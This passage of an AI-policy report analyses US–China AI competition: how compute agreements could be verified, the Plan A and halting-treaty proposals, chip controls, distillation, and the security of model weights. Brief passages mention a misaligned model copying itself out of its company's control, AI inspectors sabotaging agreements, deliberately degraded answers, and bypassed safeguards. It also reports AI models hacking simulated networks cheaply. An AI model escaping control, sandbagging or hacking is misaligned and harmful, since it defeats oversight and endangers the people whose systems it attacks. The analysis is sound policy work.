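Your government therefore has to value the shared world more than 56% as much as a world it leads. If it thought rushing carried only a 5% risk, it would have to value the shared world at least 95% as much.

A government also has to trust its rival enough to hold back. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 57% likely to do the same. That threshold drops to 21% if the government has an 80% chance of detecting cheating early enough to restart and race on equal terms. Good checking can therefore make an agreement worthwhile even for a government that thinks its rival will probably cheat.

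### Finding the computing power

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can detect their heat. Electricity records help tell a working data centre from a warehouse. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

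Satellites are much worse at finding a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building than at finding a large data centre, so inspectors would also count chips. They could start with the output of the few factories that make advanced AI chips, subtract the chips they have seen in declared data centres, and trace the rest through customer records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that can be verified now or soon.

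*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could still hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

### Checking what a cluster computes

Once both governments know about a data centre, they need to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside it. The simplest tool is a power meter. Thousands of chips training a model work in step, so their total power use rises and falls in large swings. Chips that answer users' questions tend to draw less power, and more evenly. IFP reports early evidence that this difference is easy to detect when nobody tries to hide it. It is still unclear whether a meter would work against a company that disguised its training.

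A stronger method is to record a cluster's traffic and recompute part of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system of this kind, which would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares what the cluster is doing, for instance running one approved model for the public.
2. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out, and the operator commits to the records so that it can't alter them later.
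3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. Isolated computers run the same inputs through the approved model and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

Answers from the approved model will match, but data from a secret training run won't. Inspectors need to check only a small random sample. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is only 0.1%, the chance falls to 39%, and inspectors would need about 5,000 records to get back to 99%.

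The isolated computers would handle the operator's secrets, so they must be able to send out almost nothing except a verdict. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a first version of such a system. That version uses devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, and a checking cluster with a tightly limited outgoing connection.

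The two governments also need records that both believe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic without a chip that both sides trust. The method supplies raw evidence that other tools would have to check against the rules, and it can't reveal undeclared data centres.

An AI inspector could check things that traffic doesn't show. It would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, report only whether the company had kept the rules, and then have its memory wiped. The United States could learn that a Chinese company had complied without learning how its models work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out two difficulties. Outsiders have to be sure the review happens every time it should, and the AI doing it has to be competent, hard to trick and unwilling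 to sabotage the agreement. IFP expects inspectors and cheats to keep trying to outdo each other, and would combine several methods and check whether the results match.

| Tool | State in 2026 | What AI labour could add |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Usable now for large sites | Faster searches for sites that look suspicious |
| Chip counting | Sales records exist, but no shared register | Matching of factory, sales and customs records |
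| Power meters | Promising when nobody cheats | Attempts to disguise training, and ways to see through them |
| Recording and recomputing | Designs, but no proven system at full scale | Software, and attacks on it to find weaknesses |
| AI inspectors | Mostly an idea, though companies use similar tools to find bugs | The inspectors themselves |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on several tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. By IFP's own optimistic estimate, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. In a field this small, even a modest amount of AI labour could multiply the work on software and security testing. But people would still have to build and install the devices, and each government would want its own engineers to search them for back doors.

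*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checks on data centres could be ready within a few years, given a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account of the *AI 2040* scenario by one of its contributors, estimates one to two years. Both are longer than most leads, so work on the checks would have to start well before a pause.

### AI 2040's Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres, which each country lets the other audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. AI companies keep training and selling models, but below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it, when AI systems are about as capable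 as top human experts, and those systems work on alignment until about 2040.

Each country would still regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that later hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. This is small compared with the lead the United States would give up. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

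The plan would also make AI research public. A company would gain less from a secret breakthrough, and outsiders could examine new methods for danger. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

A hidden project could use the same research. By the catch-up formula, a project with 1.5% of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader in about four years, less than the planned pause. The scenario's forecasters think a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They may be right if a small secret team makes slow progress, but the team could skip some of the work by using published research.

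The scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that if either government broke the deal, the other could destroy the computing power it needed for a race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, but these data centres would not survive one. In a false alarm, each government would have a reason to strike or seize the other's data centres before losing its own. This worry seems justified, because destroying a data centre would kill far fewer people than a nuclear strike, so a frightened government might try it sooner. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host the data centres.

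*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, calls the plan only half a deal because it has no real procedures for making decisions. For example, American officials might think the next model is safe while Chinese officials don't. If raising the ceiling requires both countries to agree, either can block it indefinitely, and the other may leave the deal.

A five-year pause might also be too long to hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which each country stays in as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. Monitoring has to be more intensive when a country that cheats could catch up quickly. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy. But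 both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 the follower could catch up in under six months, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

| Case | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

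Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so the exact months mean little. The model shows why cheaper monitoring can provide more time even after both countries have signed. It also gives a reason to limit chip production, since the time left to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Plan A would give the two governments enough control over factories to do this. But its economy depends on a boom in computing power, which also determines the size of the yearly payment to citizens.

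### A treaty that only halts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could still use existing models.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so repeating its training would be illegal. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

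The United States and China would lead the coalition, but Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a US–China agreement without wider enforcement perhaps a couple of years. They admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, hurting financial markets and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

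A halt would be easier to check than a limit that changes over time, because inspectors would never have to judge whether a new model was safe. But a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, then in four years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable.

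Research is much harder to check than chips. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need larger tests, which inspectors are more likely to notice. A ban would also deter most people, and Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10% of its former level. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, and many of them involve watching people as well as machines, which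 has its own drawbacks.

Carlsmith compares the problem to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years despite the convention. He thinks a determined government could enforce a research ban at home, but would struggle to rule out a secret programme by a rival state. If each government expects the other to continue in secret, both may do so, even if both would prefer to stop. This is a bigger problem for the treaty than for Plan A, because a halt that may have to last decades depends more on the research ban, which is the part inspectors are worst at checking.

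### Approving the next model

A pause needs a way to approve stronger AI if it is to end safely. Within one country, a company could show a regulator its safety case, meaning its evidence and arguments that the next model will be safe, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets from competitors. Rival countries have no obvious equivalent. If Chinese officials sat on an international panel, the United States would expect American methods to reach Beijing, and from there any hidden Chinese project, so each approval could shorten the pause.

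Plan A avoids the problem by making the research public anyway, but Carlsmith thinks national security officials would find this very hard to accept, especially in the leading country. That country would have to give away its advantage in methods and could not take it back if the deal collapsed. The treaty approves nothing until the danger has passed, which postpones the problem until the end of the halt. Carlsmith also mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral panels as possible compromises.

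Approving a new model would probably be harder for an AI inspector than checking compliance. Inspectors can test a narrow claim like "This cluster ran only the approved model" by recomputing samples. A safety case is a long argument about a system that nobody has used yet, and a suspicious government is unlikely to accept a one-word answer from an AI as proof that its rival's next model is safe.

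### Offering something in return

Checking compliance makes cheating less dangerous, and sharing benefits gives governments more reason to keep an agreement. In the example at the start of this section, a government that valued a shared world at 50 would race even if its rival held back. If a promise of medicines, income and access to AI raised that value to 60, holding back would be worth 54, while racing would still be worth 50.

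The best-known precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Almost every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for a similar agreement on AI chips, with an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

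Plan A makes a comparable offer to countries other than the United States and China. Those that follow the rules get data centres, access to the best permitted AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for countries that still refuse. Access to AI over the internet suits this bargain because the supplier can cut it off as soon as a country breaks the rules. But a country could keep a data centre on its own soil after leaving the agreement, as it could a reactor.

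The nuclear bargain is less useful as a model for China, which already has advanced AI. Carlsmith quotes two proposals from 2024 that address this problem. Amodei suggested that democracies first gain a clear advantage, then share the benefits of AI with countries that support their strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a deal that included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits.

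Both proposals require the United States to race first, which uses up time it could have spent on safety. China would also have to believe a country with overwhelming power would keep its promises. An offer made while the two are closer would be easier to believe, because China could still respond if the United States broke its word. In Gan's model, though, closer rivals need more monitoring. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

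### Cheap early steps

Governments can start building verification tools before they decide whether to slow AI development. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could mean pausing it, because governments could check only crude limits. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry set up a consortium to develop the tools and lend researchers the hardware to test them. One rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Few university laboratories can afford that, but it would be a minor expense for a large AI company.

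IFP would also hold a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others, for example to run models but not train them. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. IFP admits that the contest couldn't reproduce an attack by a powerful state, but it would reveal some weaknesses before anyone relied on the tools. A pilot data centre would then show whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

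Government research agencies could pay for work that companies have little reason to fund. During the Cold War, the US military's research agency ran Project Vela to develop ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. IFP wants a similar programme to develop tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement. It also wants intelligence agencies to find large foreign data centres in case a deal comes before those tools are ready.

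Most of these steps would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than researchers fear. For instance, companies could use the same tools to prove to each other that they had kept dangerous virology data out of their models. But China may distrust tools developed under American leadership. IFP accepts this drawback because it thinks speed matters more, but it also recommends that the two governments discuss which tools they would use and whether a third party should do the auditing. By early December 2026, the governments' contacts on AI had led only to steps towards an incident hotline. If a crisis made both willing to sign an agreement next year, they would still have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and large numbers of human inspectors.

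## Keeping chips and model outputs from rivals

A government that can't reach an agreement with a rival can still try to slow the rival's AI development by withholding the resources it needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' use of these chips in other countries. At the time, American AI companies were also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. These measures seem to have delayed some Chinese models by weeks or months, and the November 2026 rule could delay others for longer.

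### What a rival loses with its chips

With fewer chips, a company can test fewer new methods at once and has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones. It can also run fewer AI workers, which will matter more as AI takes over the research.

The catch-up formula roughly estimates this loss. The table shows how much longer a rival would need to match a leader that has stopped, depending on how quickly better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result.

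| Computing power the rival loses | 4-month halving time | 8-month halving time | 14-month halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 25% | 1.7 months | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 16 months | 28 months |

Leaky controls add very little lead time, and each further cut in the rival's access adds more than the one before. The gains will be smaller than the table shows if the rival can copy the leader's methods.

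Controls on sales also work slowly, because the rival keeps the chips it already has. If a Chinese company planned to double its stock in a year, a complete ban on new chips would take the full year to cut its computing power to half of what it had planned. But if the company rents its chips, the owner can cut off access in a day.

### Why the United States can do this

The most advanced AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. Much of this equipment contains American technology, and the US government uses that to claim authority over sales between other countries.

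It can therefore intervene when a company sells chips, when a data centre rents them out, or when a factory buys the machines to make them. Controls on chips work faster, but a smuggler can carry a chip in a suitcase. Controls on machines should hold for longer, because the largest machines are the size of a bus and need regular help from the manufacturer, and China would need years to develop its own.

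### The rules in late 2026

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced a rule against this, which it says is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips,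 which could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months if they ran at 40% of their top speed.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could still try to rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it would work for small experiments or for running AI workers.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China. American companies operating there are largely exempt.

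Congress may soon go further. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House was expected to vote on it as early as that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, require businesses to track their chips, and press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the equipment measure, but that it would still block several important tools that China can buy now.

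The Blackwell ban would leave one large gap. The government still allows some sales of the H200, Nvidia's previous generation, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice the work of an H200, so a Chinese company with enough licences and electricity could make up the difference by buying about twice as many. The bill could also change. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a similar measure from the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

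### How much delay the controls cause

The most specific estimate is for Moonshot. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

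The effect on the American lead depends on how much better each new model is. If Moonshot's releases bring as much progress as before but take twice as long, its pace halves. Starting three months behind, it would be nine months behind after a year. If the leader then stopped, Moonshot would need 18 months to catch up at its slower pace. But Moonshot might keep improving its models at the old pace and only release them less often. Its newest public model would then be about three months older on average, but Moonshot itself would be hardly any further behind.

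Moonshot may not lose all its overseas access, because data centres can apply for licences or stay under the threshold. Delaying one company also doesn't lengthen the lead if another Chinese company with more chips takes its place.

Another Chinese company, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and missed the date. One of the sources said the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. That would be a delay of weeks or months. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models up to four times its size because of a new design. If that is true, a chip shortage may be less of a handicap than one would expect from the number of chips alone.

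Four years of chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following American ones within months, but nobody knows how close they would be without the controls. Enforcement has also been weak. In July 2026, a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official was right, Kimi K3's success is a reason to enforce the controls better, not evidence that chips don't matter.

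Chips that Chinese companies can't use remain available to everyone else. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. The fall may have other causes. But if controls do make chips cheaper for American companies, they help those companies extend their lead and also reach dangerous AI sooner, which could leave less time for safety work.

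### Copying through a model's answers

A company short of chips can use fewer of them through distillation. It sends questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model does the heavy computing once, and its answers can be reused in training many times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual training examples. They used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

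Distillation is a common and generally legal technique, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking these restrictions with millions of requests that yielded billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", and used software that switched to another route when one was blocked.

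Price is unlikely to stop rivals from buying model outputs. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, far less than training a leading model.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

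The agencies' published evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had first released V3 and R1 by January 2025, and the two American models came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models, but the list can't be right as written. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

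The delay of Z.AI's model is some of the best evidence that distillation matters. One person familiar with the company blamed the delay partly on American developers' improved safeguards against copying, which suggests that Z.AI couldn't easily replace what it had been getting from their models. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and companies that use it still need chips. Calling distillation the "main reason" therefore seems too strong on the public evidence, though "one factor" may understate its role. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new safeguards or the new chip rule caused it.

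A rival can distil a model only if it has access to it. If a leader keeps a model private for three months and copying it then takes two, a rival that relied entirely on copying would stay at least five months behind. Keeping the model private for two more months would increase that lag to at least seven. The leader would lose revenue while the model was private, but if it paused and kept its best systems private, its rivals would eventually stop making progress through distillation.

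### What AI labour could add

Chip smugglers leave traces in sales records, customs forms, company registers and electricity bills. Human investigators can follow only a few of these trails, but AI systems could compare millions of records and look for chips that left a factory and never reached their supposed buyer. Such systems might help in cases like Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, and that the company denies it.

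The November rule creates similar work for officials who check licences. They need to know who ultimately owns a data centre's customers and whether several sites secretly work as one. The New York Times has reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. An AI system could trace such connections for every applicant and repeat the check each month, since the rule still applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

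AI companies can use the same kind of labour against distillation. The agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. They also want companies to compare records with each other, because someone copying a model can spread requests over many providers.

The main difficulty is catching copiers without punishing ordinary customers. Suppose 10,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 109,000 accounts, of which only 8% would belong to copiers. At ten minutes per account, one person would need about nine years of working time to review them all. AI systems could do it in a day. If their check were as accurate as the detector and its errors were independent of the detector's,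 89% of the accounts flagged by both would belong to copiers.

The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers. A company that did this would sometimes mislead innocent customers. It would also be training or instructing its model to do worse work on purpose, a behaviour that safety researchers are trying to rule out.

Governments still need people to inspect warehouses, bring cases to court and persuade other countries to help. Rivals can use AI too, to set up shell companies or to make bulk requests look like ordinary use. Stopping smuggling can deny a rival only the computing power it gets from smuggled chips. If those chips made up a tenth of its computing power, stopping all smuggling would gain about five weeks of lead time on the central estimate.

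### What controls could cost

Controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry, though it wanted one anyway and a ban on chipmaking equipment makes one harder to build. Chinese factories that catch up in 2035 would be too late to affect a leader that needs a few extra months around 2030, but they would matter much more for an agreement meant to last a decade. With a separate Chinese supply chain, inspectors would have more chip factories to watch, in a country with more reason to hide its output.

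Controls may also damage the relations that such an agreement needs. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's angry reaction in July, when Congress moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill. The November rule took effect during a summit in Shenzhen that both presidents were due to attend. In the stag hunt between the two countries, Beijing can take each restriction as evidence that the United States intends to race.

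The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They promised nothing specific. Controls could even help negotiations, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. That works better if the president can lift a restriction quickly, so an 18-month ban written into law would be harder to trade away.

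The United States could also use the extra time to race. The November rule sets no limit on American companies' development, and BIS describes American leadership in AI as something to protect. A government that wanted the time for safety would have to slow its own companies with a separate measure, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed. Controls could help it do so without losing ground to China. If losing overseas chips halved the pace of every leading Chinese company for a year, the United States would gain six months, slightly more than the delay Lifland expects from a strict version of that waiting period.

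## Cyber work that protects or extends a lead

Chip controls do little to preserve a lead if a rival can break into the leader's computers and copy its best model. Developers and governments could use AI labour to guard the leader's models, to repair widely used software before rivals have equally good AI hackers, and to disrupt a rival's AI project with cyberattacks. Guarding models has the clearest effect on lead time, because a theft can end a lead in a day. Repairing software doesn't slow a rival, but it makes it less dangerous to let the rival catch up. Disruption could lengthen a lead, though nobody has shown that it would work against a large AI project.

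### Why a stolen model ends a lead

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Making the file can take months and tens of thousands of chips, but copying it takes hours. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single hard drive.

By the catch-up formula, a rival with a quarter of a paused leader's computing power would need 16 months to match the leader's model. If the rival stole a copy, it would have the model the same day. It would still have only a quarter of the chips, so the leader could pull ahead again by resuming development, but that would end the pause.

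Thieves can also take methods. The American research organisation RAND warns that stolen research insights could save a rival years of work. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, whereas a company can keep weights on a few secured servers. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

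A company also has to guard against its own AI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. A misaligned model with these skills might copy itself to outside computers, where the company could no longer pause it.

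### The highest security level and its cost in speed

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a company could keep out at each. According to the summary in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the lowest, SL1, stops attackers with little skill and few resources, and the highest, SL5, stops experts working for a state.

Greenblatt argues that a company needs SL5 once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A thief who steals such a model also gets the speed-up. If the leader then stayed paused for safety work, the thief could overtake it within weeks.

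Even SL5 would not make theft impossible. If a state that made the theft a top priority had a 10 to 20% chance of succeeding against SL5 over two years, the risk during a six-month pause would be about 3 to 5%. That would be a great improvement, but companies have been slow to prepare for SL5. The FAR.AI talk, given when OpenAI's o3 was new, warned that developers were not on track even to have SL5 as an option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 people drafting a standard that covers buildings, staff and suppliers as well as networks. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 faster.

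The main drawback of SL5 for a company in a race is that it slows research. Fewer people can work with the model directly, and engineers have to vet each new tool before anyone uses it. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts.

Take a company with a six-month lead whose research slows by a quarter under strict security. Its chance of losing the model to a thief before it pauses is 60% with ordinary security and 10% with strict security. If a theft costs it the whole lead, then:

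expected lead = chance of no theft × (6 months − months lost to slower research)

| Time under strict security before the pause | Months lost | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 4.1 months |
| 12 months | 3 | 2.7 months |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 1.4 months |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a company would want to switch to strict security late. Secure buildings and special hardware take years to plan and build, though, so the sensible course is to prepare early and accept the slowdown only when the models are valuable enough for a state to want to steal them.

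### How well AI can hack

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder simulation with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

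The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

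Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. An AI company with SL5 should be far harder to break into. But at $168 an attempt, a state could try a thousand times for $168,000, so a company can no longer count on attacks being too expensive to attempt. Its security staff would have to detect the early attempts and block the attacker.

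A company can use the same models to attack its own network first and fix the weaknesses they find. This is probably the best use of AI labour in cyber work for a company with a short lead, because people can check whether a repair works and the benefit is immediate.

### A few months for repairs

Once someone releases an open-weight model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones, anyone can use it, and nobody can recall it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, defenders have until about June 2027 before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

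The period may be shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had stayed roughly the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

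Anthropic has already tried to use its lead for defense. It first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 highly capable.

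In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, Uren agreed with Western intelligence agencies that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious users any longer (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). That was probably right, but a restricted release can still be useful if defenders use the delay to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

AI speeds up some repairs more than others. It can find flaws and suggest fixes quickly, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But somebody still has to test each fix and install it on every affected machine. A hospital can't let an AI agent rewrite its systems overnight without testing the changes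 first, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's computer.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once attackers have models like this, software makers have to deliver a fix almost as soon as they publish it.

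The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that the repair period after Mythos Preview has ended. As of September, the NCSC had seen record numbers of repairs but no matching rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September, which it linked partly to cheap, capable open models. The agency also blamed illegally resold access to closed models and widely available attack software, so GLM-5.3 may not have been the main cause. None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new, so some victims had not used the time they had to fix them, and more time would have helped them very little.

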